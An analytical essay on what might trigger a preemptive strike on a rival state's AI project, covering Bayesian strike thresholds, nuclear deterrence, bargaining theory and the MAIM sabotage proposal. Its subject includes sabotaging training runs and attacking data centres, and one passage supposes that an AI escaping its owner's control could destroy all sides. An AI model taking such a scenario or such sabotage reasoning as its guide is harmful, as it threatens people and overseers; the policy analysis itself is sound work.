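# What would trigger a preemptive strike on a rival's AI project

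## Background: the fear of being disabled and the search for a trigger

The United States and China lead a competition to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds human ability. Some strategists expect the winner to gain enough military power to disarm everyone else. If the government of a trailing state, meaning one that is behind in frontier AI, believes this, it has a reason to strike the leading state's AI project while it still can. A strike here means any hostile act that stops or delays the project, from covert computer sabotage to missiles. It is harder to say what would convince the government that the moment had come. Analysts have proposed several triggers, meaning observable events that might convince it: AI systems taking over AI research, a government crash programme, a jump in computing power, or a sudden gain in the ability to break into computer networks.

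Imagine that the trailing state's intelligence service intercepts a message in which an engineer at a laboratory in the leading state tells a colleague that their newest model has run a month of research almost unaided and that the company will keep it in-house. Satellite images from the same week show extra cooling equipment at the company's largest data centre. One analyst thinks this is the start of runaway progress that will leave her country defenceless within the year. Another thinks that the engineer is boasting, the product is delayed and the extra cooling is for a hot summer. The head of government must decide which analyst to believe. Acting on a false alarm would mean attacking a nuclear power over nothing, but ignoring a real warning might mean losing the last chance to respond. Either the United States or China could face this decision.

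### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. These are working definitions, and specialists disagree about both. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, differ in how they use these terms. Karl Mueller includes autonomous self-improvement in his definition of AGI. James Fearon applies the term to almost anything computers do that until recently only people could do, and he calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder more than a definition of superintelligence. Miles Brundage prefers to avoid both terms. Because of this disagreement, a head of government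 would learn very little from a report that "the rival has reached AGI" until someone explained which definition was meant.

An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that would follow if AI systems designed, trained and tested better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. In the extreme case, AI would go from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations (FLOP), chips or megawatts of data-centre power. Brundage identifies compute as the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to track, because few firms make the advanced chips and large clusters need conspicuous construction and a lot of electricity.

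### Between preemption and prevention

Strategists call a first strike preemptive if the attacker believes it is about to be attacked itself. A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that would mature later, because the attacker thinks it is better to fight now than in some years' time. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be lawful, while a merely preventive one usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the two. Brundage, for instance, uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from ever achieving an intolerable capability, which Mueller would call preventive.

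The nature of AI development helps blur the line between preemptive and preventive strikes. By the ordinary standard, an attack on a laboratory is plainly preventive, because training a model is neither an attack nor a sign that one is imminent, and the model may turn out to be harmless. Yet the usual argument for tolerating preemption is that a state that waits any longer will lose the ability to defend itself, and a rival's AI project could in theory remove that ability long before anyone commits a hostile act.

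Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if a rival could still deter the leader after superintelligence existed, then superintelligence would not confer a decisive military advantage. So if it would confer one, any attack has to come before the project is finished. The deduction is valid, but it depends entirely on the premise that superintelligence would confer such an advantage, which Katzke and Futerman take from advocates of an American race to superintelligence and do not themselves defend. For the premise to be true, they say, the gain in military capability would have to be extremely rapid or come in a single leap, because rivals could match a gradual one with projects of their own. The gain would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

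### What a disabling advantage would consist of

A disabling advantage is a lead that would let its holder neutralise a rival's defences, nuclear deterrent or AI programme before the rival could respond. The nuclear version gets most of the attention. Deterrence between nuclear powers rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to defeat a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon at once, which planners call a splendid first strike. It could cut the command and communications networks that leaders use to order retaliation. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that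 survived its attack.

A second form is crippling cyber power. Fearon allows that one side might use AGI to clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling the other's command and surveillance systems. He thinks this could greatly strengthen that side's conventional forces, at least for a while, but does not know whether it is realistic. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks AGI would most plausibly outperform people in the cyber realm, but he points out that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try.

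The leader could also sabotage the trailing state's own AI programme to make its lead permanent. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI might tempt states into war both to secure its benefits for themselves and to deny them to rivals, and Mueller expects that a state which already had AGI might attack to keep its position. Sabotage is probably the easiest of the three to carry out, since a state can corrupt a training run without having to find its rival's submarines. Nuclear weapons would also do little to protect the trailing state's place in the AI race, since Mueller is surely right that some attacks are too limited or too ambiguous to carry much risk of nuclear retaliation.

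### Would nuclear vulnerability survive AGI?

Fearon makes the fullest case that it would. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and because no reliable defence exists against a state that has protected its forces carefully. That is why North Korea, despite its tiny economy, is quite secure against invasion by the United States. AGI could undo this only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence.

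The disarming strike would need to hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons together. The defender's counter-moves are comparatively simple, and many of them require no AGI:

- It can multiply decoys, which makes the attacker's search harder at little cost.
- It can air-gap its command systems, that is, cut them off physically from outside networks, and authenticate orders with randomised codes on paper.
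- It can change the means of delivery. Russia, worried by American missile defence, has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop, and a desperate state could smuggle small devices into the attacker's territory in advance.

Fearon's other argument is that an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. The strike involves a sequence of thousands of uncertain steps, so nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success, even if a very capable AI planned it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the same holds for cyberattacks on nuclear command networks, since testing the malware on the real system might look like the start of a war. A small error could be disastrous because a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

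The testing argument seems to me-proof against raw intelligence in a way that the list of counter-moves is not.

*Correction: the garbled sentence above should read: "The testing argument holds up against raw intelligence better than the list of counter-moves does."*

Fearon concedes he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or extort the people inside an air-gapped system, but he adds that a state facing such a power would have worse problems than the vulnerability of its nuclear forces.

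In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) takes the opposite view, that the obstacle is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses a spending contest. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor's cost fell to $100,000, the defender would win. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, enough for a country leading in AI to afford radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending. Those figures show how much of the spending is office work, but not that AI will do that work, and cheaper satellites would not make the testing problem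 any easier.

Still, a trailing state can fear a strike without believing it would be perfect. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a long-standing American policy of damage limitation, based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A rival that thinks this way might run risks that Fearon's reasoning rules out.

For Winter-Levy, the danger also depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, and he accepts that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods. Some gains, such as a vast new missile shield, would be easy to see, but better software for analysing satellite images and intercepts that a state already collects would be nearly invisible. So Fearon's argument is the stronger one if progress is gradual, but it is much less certain if progress is fast.

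### Acting on a belief

Brundage warns that if a government's leaders thought a rival was close to AI that could instantly neutralise their nuclear deterrent, the perceived imperative to strike first "could become overwhelming", even on incomplete information. The Cold War rivals had years to develop doctrines, hotlines and habits of military dialogue, but Brundage expects AI to change the strategic situation, or at least to seem able to, within weeks or months.

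This can be true even if Fearon is right about the technology. Mueller argues that the actual pace and power of AI matter less for deterrence and stability than what decision-makers believe about them. A government might therefore attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Weisiger, who shares Fearon's doubts, similarly concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders accept inflated claims about it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* applies the same idea to nuclear forces, linking the risks that countries will take with AI to their beliefs about technological progress.

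Such beliefs would come partly from salesmanship. Mueller observes that AI companies have strong incentives to promise transformative power, because the promise attracts investment, and that the American government has a relatively small voice. An analyst in Beijing who takes the promises literally has reason to be alarmed.

Leaders' beliefs can also discourage a strike. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer to let American firms pay for the pioneering work and then copy the results, or might doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private laboratory had built. Winter-Levy points out that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, whereas life after losing an AI race is hard to picture. Leaders would have to calculate separately how probable the danger must be before a strike makes sense, but they would start from these beliefs.

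### Three tests for a trigger

A trigger has to give a state that already fears a rival's AI project a reason to strike on a particular day. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. One of its objections is that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". A usable threshold would need three properties.

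A trigger would have to be visible from outside the project. Sarah Kreps, writing in the RAND collection, contrasts AI with nuclear forces, where rivals could count missiles. Progress in AI is harder to observe because it takes place in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Large data centres are easier to see, but a state may operate machines in another country and hide who controls them.

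A trigger would have to be specific to the danger. Brundage thinks that externally visible signals alone are unlikely to reveal whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. The number of chips also doesn't determine how capable the resulting system is, since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

The trigger would also have to come early enough to act on. Pimpale argues that sabotaging the leader's programme works only early, because once the gap is wide the leader has already trained the systems that matter. The trailing state also needs time to check the report, choose a target and prepare the strike.

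These requirements conflict. Chip orders and building sites are visible years ahead, but they look much the same whether the owner wants a disabling advantage or more customers. A demonstrated ability to blind a nuclear command network would be specific enough, but by then the trailing state might no longer be able to strike.

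## Strike or wait: how strong the evidence would have to be

A trailing state will usually see vague signs of a disabling advantage before it sees convincing ones. Its government has to decide how sure it must be before it strikes, and whether to risk waiting until it is surer. A short calculation helps with both decisions. All the numbers below are illustrative, and a government would need more than four numbers to decide on war, but the calculation shows which beliefs matter most and how much the answer changes when one of them does.

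### The threshold for a strike

Let p be the probability that the leader is close to a disabling advantage. L is the loss the trailing state would suffer if the advantage arrived, s is the chance that a strike would prevent the advantage, and C is the loss the trailing state would expect from striking, including from possible retaliation.

A state that never strikes has an expected loss of p × L. A state that strikes pays C whatever happens, and it still suffers L if the danger was real and the strike failed, so its expected loss is C + p × (1 − s) × L. The second figure is smaller than the first when

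p × s × L > C

Suppose that L is 100, C is 30 and s is 0.5. Striking then beats never striking when p is above 30 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 0.6.

This standard is less cautious than it may sound. If a government struck whenever it was exactly 60 per cent confident, and that confidence was well founded, four in ten of its strikes would hit harmless projects. Half of the other six would fail, so only three in ten would stop a real danger. Striking is still justified under this calculation because L is so much larger than C.

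The threshold also depends on the kind of strike:

| Kind of strike (illustrative figures, L = 100) | C | s | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyber sabotage | 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Missiles against data centres | 30 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The same missiles, with nuclear retaliation more likely | 60 | 0.5 | None, since p would have to exceed 1 |

Covert sabotage has a low threshold because the attacker loses little by trying it, even though it seldom works. On these figures it remains the better choice until p reaches about 0.83, above which missiles are worth the attacker's greater losses. So evidence too weak to justify an air attack could still justify a covert operation, at least if the attacker expects to keep it secret. If the leader discovers the sabotage and retaliates, the attacker loses much more than 5.

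Small disagreements about the chance of retaliation can change whether a strike is justified. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 300 on this scale, a one-in-ten chance of causing one accounts for all 30 points of C in the second row. At one in five, C doubles to 60, and no amount of evidence would justify the missiles.

The chance of success is just as hard to judge. A strike that destroys a data centre may only delay the leader, who can rebuild. The benefit is then only what the trailing state could do with the extra time, such as catching up or protecting its nuclear forces better, and that may be worth far less than L.

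### How far a sign should move the estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It starts with the probability before the evidence arrived (the prior) and adjusts it by comparing how often such evidence appears when the danger is real with how often it appears when there is no danger.

Suppose the trailing state starts with a 5 per cent prior that the leader's project is dangerous. Its analysts then learn that the leader's main laboratory is keeping its best model in-house, which they would expect in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such projects, 50 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would show the sign. The other 950 would be harmless, but 190 of them would show it too. So only 40 of the 230 projects with the sign would be dangerous, which raises p to about 17 per cent. The alarm is still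 probably false, because harmless projects are so much more common.

A second sign of the same strength would raise p to 46 per cent and a third to 77 per cent, provided the signs are independent. Independence here means that one sign doesn't make the others more likely, either among harmless projects or among dangerous ones. The trailing state passes the threshold of 0.6 only with the third sign.

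A government's prior matters as much as the evidence. A government that started at 20 per cent would reach 80 per cent after two signs, while one that started at 1 per cent would be at 39 per cent after three and would need a fourth. Two governments could therefore reason correctly from the same intelligence and still disagree about whether to attack.

Real signs are seldom independent. A company that expects more customers will order chips, sign power contracts, hire security guards and publish less of its research, all for the same innocent reason. Suppose a second sign appears in 60 per cent of the harmless cases that already show the first, and in 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. It raises p from 17 per cent to only 24 per cent, whereas an independent sign would have raised it to 46. If two agencies have both picked up the same engineer's boasting, the second report should leave p at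 17 per cent. An analyst who counts it as new evidence will badly overestimate the danger.

The rates of 80 and 20 per cent are the weakest part of the exercise. A doctor can look up how often a test gives a positive result in healthy patients, because other doctors have tested many of them. Nobody has watched an AI project reach a disabling advantage, so analysts would have to guess how such a project looks from outside. If 40 per cent of harmless projects show each sign, instead of the assumed 20, three independent signs leave p at 30 per cent rather than 77.

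### What waiting is worth

Besides striking now or never striking, a government can wait for better evidence and strike later if the danger proves real. But a later strike may be less likely to work, because the leader will have had time to disperse its computers, copy its models or improve its defences.

If p = 0.7, which is above the threshold, an immediate strike is worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 − 30, or 5, compared with never striking. Suppose that waiting a few months would show for certain whether the danger was real, but would cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4. The state would then strike only in the 70 per cent of cases where the danger was real, and each of those strikes would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 30, or 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, which is better than striking immediately. If the chance of success fell to 0.35, waiting would be worth only 3.5, and an immediate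 strike would be better. The two options break even when the later strike has about a 37 per cent chance of success.

Being able to wait also raises the confidence needed to justify striking now. If a later strike has a 0.4 chance of success (s = 0.4), striking now is the best choice only when p is above 0.75. The threshold drops to 0.67 when s is 0.35, and to 0.6 when s is 0.3, because a delayed strike is then no longer worth launching. A government that believes its window is closing will therefore accept weaker evidence than one that thinks it has time. An adviser who wants war can lower the required confidence by exaggerating how soon the opportunity will vanish, even without exaggerating the danger.

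These figures overstate the value of waiting in one way, because waiting rarely settles the question completely. Suppose the delay brings only one more sign, which appears in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and the state strikes if it sees that sign. With a later success rate of 0.4, waiting is worth 3.8, less than the 5 from striking at once. If the sign appeared in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones, waiting would be worth 5.4, slightly more than striking at once. So a state has reason to wait when it expects specific, reliable news, perhaps from a spy inside the project. It gains much less by waiting in the general hope that matters will become clearer.

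### Why gradual progress offers no moment to strike

Much of the evidence about AI arrives in small pieces, such as a somewhat better model, a slightly larger data centre, or another task that engineers hand over to machines. If each such report is 1.2 times as likely when a disabling advantage is near as when none is coming, and the reports are independent, a trailing state that starts at 5 per cent needs nineteen of them to pass the 0.6 threshold. The eighteenth raises p to 58 per cent and the nineteenth to 63, though the nineteenth is no stronger than the others. A head of government who attacked because of it would struggle to explain to allies, or to her own public, why she had not acted the month before.

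The threshold can also rise while the state waits. If the leader spends those months spreading its work over more sites, and s falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the state needs a p of 0.75 before striking beats never striking, so it must wait for a twenty-third report. If s falls to 0.3, even certainty would not be enough. The trailing state can therefore wait for stronger evidence until a strike is no longer worthwhile, without an attack having made sense at any point.

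*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a forum post that proposes a shared international AI programme, predicts that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, and argues that this gives rivals a reason to act before it comes. That prediction does weaken the case for waiting, since a delay that brings no clear answer is worth little. But a rival that cannot recognise the moment will also find it hard to become 60 per cent sure that it is near. Whether this uncertainty leads the rival to attack or do nothing depends mostly on its prior estimate and on how much it expects to lose by striking.

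### When a bargain fails

The calculation assumes that the danger from the leader is fixed, but the leader could also offer a deal. War destroys wealth and lives, so some peaceful settlement would normally leave both sides better off than fighting. For example, the leader might promise the trailing state independence and a share of the wealth from the leader's AI systems. Political scientists who study war as a failure of bargaining ask why two governments would ever reject such a deal.

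The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a state growing stronger cannot guarantee it will keep its promises later. Suppose a state could fight now on fairly good terms but expects its rival to gain power. To keep the peace, the rival must offer at least as much as the declining state could get by fighting today. Part of what it offers would be due in the future, when the rival will be strong enough to withhold it. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

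Powell gives an exact condition for bargaining to break down. The shift in power from one period to the next must be larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stakes after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. In the simplest version, two patient states divide some territory in repeated rounds. The rising state's chance of winning a war increases by an amount Δ after the first round and then stays where it is, and a war would destroy a fraction d of what is at stake. The declining state prefers to fight when

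Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys 20 per cent of the stakes, the shift Δ must exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys 40 per cent, Δ must exceed 67 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough.

The speed of the shift matters because the inequality applies to each period separately. Suppose that war destroys 20 per cent and that the rising state will gain 50 points in all. If the whole gain comes at once, the left side of the inequality is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2, so the declining state fights. If the gain comes in five equal steps, the left side is only 0.08 at each step, and the declining state can keep the peace with modest concessions. Gradual AI progress makes the right moment for a strike hard to identify, and in Powell's model it can also remove the reason for one.

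Nuclear weapons discourage a preventive war only if both governments expect them to keep working. The result for very destructive wars is reassuring for two nuclear powers only on that condition, because Powell's simple version keeps d constant. A future war would then hurt the stronger side as much as a present one, and the weaker side would retain some bargaining power. But a state that could disarm its rival would face a much less destructive war. If each side had an even chance in a war today that destroyed half the stakes, but a later war would destroy nothing, the same reasoning implies that the declining state would fight over any expected drop of more than 25 percentage points in its chance of winning.

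Powell finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks by states that gain from striking first, and disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. The legal difference between preemption and prevention therefore doesn't indicate how strong the temptation to strike is. An AI bargain could easily become a dispute over a source of power. If the leader calmed its rival with chips or access to its best models, it would change the balance of power that the bargain was supposed to settle.

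Superintelligence would make promises especially hard to enforce. Today, the risk of losing trade, allies and military cooperation helps keep states from breaking treaties. A state with a disabling advantage would have little to fear from angering others. It could sincerely promise to share its gains and respect its rivals' independence, but the rivals would still depend entirely on its goodwill. On this view, the trailing state objects mainly to having no way to hold the superintelligence's owner to an agreement. If someone invented a way to do so, sharing the benefits would be far more attractive than risking a nuclear war.

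*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the case for deterrence by sabotage into three claims. The argument above supports the first, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. The second, that China would therefore attack the project, needs further support. A government can be sure that the loss would be terrible and still hold back because it doubts that the danger is near or that an attack would work.

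### Secret projects and strikes without proof

In Powell's model, both states know how much power will shift and when. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask what happens when one state can arm in secret. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not from unplanned economic growth. If rivals can see a state's investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. If they cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack even without conclusive evidence, much as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

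Under the threshold formula, more effective strikes carry a similar risk. With C at 30, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the required probability from 0.6 to 0.33. A state with excellent sabotage tools would therefore act on weaker evidence, and more of its targets would turn out to be harmless.

The Debs and Monteiro model only partly fits frontier AI. Rivals can see the data centres but little of the work inside them, and the investment is largely commercial. A threat of preventive war might deter a government from starting a weapons programme, but it is less likely to deter a company from building capacity for paying customers, especially if the company's government has never decided to seek a disabling advantage.

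Even perfect transparency would not guarantee peace. The threat to strike is credible only if a strike would be worthwhile when the danger is certain. If s is 0.3 and C is 30, the attacker gains nothing even then, and the leader can ignore the threat. Information may also remove a reason for restraint. Powell observes that Britain entered the Second World War after it had become more confident about what sort of enemy it faced. Days before the war, its foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. A trailing state that learned the truth about the leader's project might likewise find that its worst fears were correct.

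In 2016 Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, whom Burdette and Demelash cite, offered a theory of nuclear proliferation and preventive war in which the problem unfolds over time. A separate calculation shows why time could matter for AI. Suppose that a trailing state knows a secret project exists, gives it a 10 per cent chance of success each year, and has no way to tell whether it has succeeded. After eight years the probability of success is 57 per cent, and in the ninth it passes 60. The state would cross its threshold through growing suspicion alone, without observing anything that would ordinarily count as a trigger.

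Uncertainty does not always make war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than earlier models predicted. That result is plausible for AI as long as progress follows a trend. A state that updates its estimates every few months can see that last year's alarming forecast was too high and become less worried. The result is less reassuring if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, because past capabilities would then be a poor guide to the next year.

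### Would leaders act at all?

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They identify four variables that shape the danger of a preventive attack, according to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Two of them, the effectiveness and the cost of the available strategies, correspond to s and C. The third is the nature of the expected shift in power, including its size and speed. The fourth is whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable, either as open war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger. This affects L, since a lead is much less frightening when the state that holds it has no wish to exploit it.

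Burdette and Demelash conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If the technology spreads slowly through economies and armies, states will feel they have time to catch up. Burdette and Demelash also recommend that states disperse and harden their data centres, so that no small group of sites is essential. In the terms used here, this would lower s and raise C, though it could also persuade a nervous rival to strike before the work was finished.

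They think war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still rates war as unlikely but compares "preventive attacks" instead of preventive wars. The first term can also cover strikes that stop short of war.

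The comparison implies that the leader is more likely to attack than the trailing state. The formula suggests this is because a state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether the technology works, and AGI might help it attack more effectively and defend itself against retaliation. But the trailing state can follow the same reasoning. If it expects the leader to attack its programme as soon as AGI is ready, it has another reason to strike first.

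Clark infers from this research that if attacks depend on leaders' belief in transformative AI, giving officials accurate warnings about its power may make them more dangerous to each other. He thinks most people would still choose to inform them, but he rightly does not regard that as a complete answer. A briefing that raises a leader's estimate of p could also persuade her to seek an agreement, and the calculation alone does not show whether she would prefer that to an attack.

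In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise the most direct doubts about whether leaders would act. They note that superintelligence is still only theoretical, and that policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A leader who thinks this way has a prior close to zero, and would need far more than three ambiguous signs to change her mind. An attack might also fail, since it is unclear whether cyber operations could stop a rival's programme. Striking the data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that appears harmless.

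These are strong reasons to expect a government to hesitate before launching missiles. They apply less to sabotage, which may have mild enough consequences that a government would attempt it even if it saw only a small probability that the threat was real. A government that saw no chance of this would have no reason to attempt sabotage either.

Disbelief might also disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues accept that leaders could risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. In that case p would be high, the loss would look enormous and little time would seem to be left for a successful strike. But engineers inside a laboratory could recognize an intelligence explosion some time before anyone in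 a rival capital did.

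## The MAIM proposal and the dispute over its red line

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments treat the start of an intelligence explosion as grounds for sabotage and warn each other of this in advance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It depends on a red line, a trigger that one state has made known to another beforehand. The leading state has to know what would cross the line, and the trailing state has to be able to tell when that has happened. Critics doubt that any event in AI development could meet both requirements.

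### From espionage to attacks on data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the country kept control of the AI, it could dominate every other state, and if it lost control, the AI might destroy all sides. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds. A government that foresees this has little reason to make an open bid for dominance, because the bid would probably fail and might start a war.

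In order of escalation, the available measures are espionage, covert operations that degrade training runs, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, gives two reasons for escalating gradually. It gives the leader in AI a chance to back down, and it lets an attacker who doesn't know whether a mild measure will work try it before a harsher one.

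The three proposers think that governments would fall into this pattern unprompted but would have to work to keep it stable. Jason Ross Arnold describes that work in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. The rivals would talk to each other and verify what they were told. They would prepare effective means of sabotage, put data centres in rural areas where an attack would spare civilians, and watch each other's progress closely.

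Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they cannot tell whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. In his later IAPS review of the debate, Delaney treats it as both and puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 25 per cent. He starts with a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. He multiplies this by a 60 per cent chance that China would then set American AI back by at least six months, and by another 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney notes that the last two figures depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

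### What would mark a project as destabilising

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reserve sabotage for an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", or for AI projects they call destabilising. Abecassis finds that they never define this red line precisely. Their appendix names some critical capabilities, including highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, but these could hardly all be triggers for a strike. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would greatly help terrorists, but it would not by itself let a state neutralise its rival's defences.

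Defenders of MAIM repeatedly propose intelligence recursion as the red line. In a post on X, Hendrycks gave thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, and called it the most credible path to superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's main critics, Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety colleague Adam Khoja define recursion as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike current work, in which AI assists human researchers. Recursion in this sense is an activity, and they fear it would produce an intelligence explosion.

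A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, explained why automated research matters more than other activities. A state is in danger when the gap between its AI and its rival's is large, however good either system is. While progress is steady, a lead of a few months is tolerable. But if automated research made progress, say, ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate.

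This is a good reason to watch for recursion, but it also makes the red line less definite. If the trailing state is about to automate its own AI research, it will be much less alarmed when the leader does the same. The leader therefore cannot know whether it has crossed the line without knowing how far behind its rival believes it is.

The word "fully" is also a problem. Suppose machines do nine-tenths of a laboratory's research while people choose the projects and approve the results. Under the definition, this is still AI-assisted research, even if progress has sped up a great deal. The laboratory might then cross the line by telling a few dozen people to stop approving results, which satellites would not detect.

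Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise that states must tell a destabilising project from acceptable use, so that they don't attack data centres that only run consumer services. For this purpose they want transparency and inspections, and eventually AI systems that help with verification. Their red line is hard to verify because it concerns how the leader uses a model. The same model might write software for paying customers and run experiments for its owner, on the same chips. A spy who stole it could find out what it can do, but would still need to learn what the laboratory was doing with it. Arnold accepts that they saw this problem, but he is not optimistic that either the United States or China would make the distinction accurately and in time.

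### Why a missile launch is easier to answer

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate that rested on each superpower's second-strike capability. Under MAD, a launch triggers retaliation. A launch happens at a definite moment, the target can usually detect it, and it does not look like routine activity. Wildeford and Delaney add that for countries outside the recognised nuclear powers, the red line is building a bomb at all, which they also consider clear and visible.

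They find no equivalent in AI. The leader could approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to fight over, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

The unclear line is one of seven differences on Wildeford and Delaney's list. They also think that AI is less visible than a nuclear attack, that states can't be certain who the attacker is, and that states don't share an understanding of the rules. They leave open whether a state could still hit back after an attack that used advanced AI, whether sabotage would work, and whether a state's own AI would stay under control.

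Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these objections apply the standards of retaliation to MAIM. Under MAIM, the trailing state acts before the danger matures, so nobody has to survive an attack and hit back. They compare this to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project still discourages the leading state.

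This resolves the objection about retaliation but makes the missing red line a bigger problem. A nuclear power retaliates against something that has already happened, while a state that acts preemptively has only its own estimate of what its rival will do next. The preemptive state therefore needs a better signal but gets a worse one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes the normal means of enforcement.

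Hendrycks and Khoja's answer about attribution is also incomplete. They want early, limited sabotage to warn the leader that it is close to the red line. But a laboratory whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, or suspect a foreign government without knowing which one. The sabotage works as a warning only if the target can tell that it was sabotage and who was responsible, so the attacker has to give up the secrecy that made covert action attractive.

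### Arnold's four problems of observation

Arnold thinks MAIM could work, but only if the rivals can see each other's progress far better than they can now. The proposal relies heavily on tracking compute, chips and data centres, which he thinks may be poor proxies for progress towards superintelligence. Better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised American policymakers in January 2025. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track these advances as well, along with talent and energy. That would give them a more accurate picture of the danger, but new algorithms are among the hardest things for outsiders to see.

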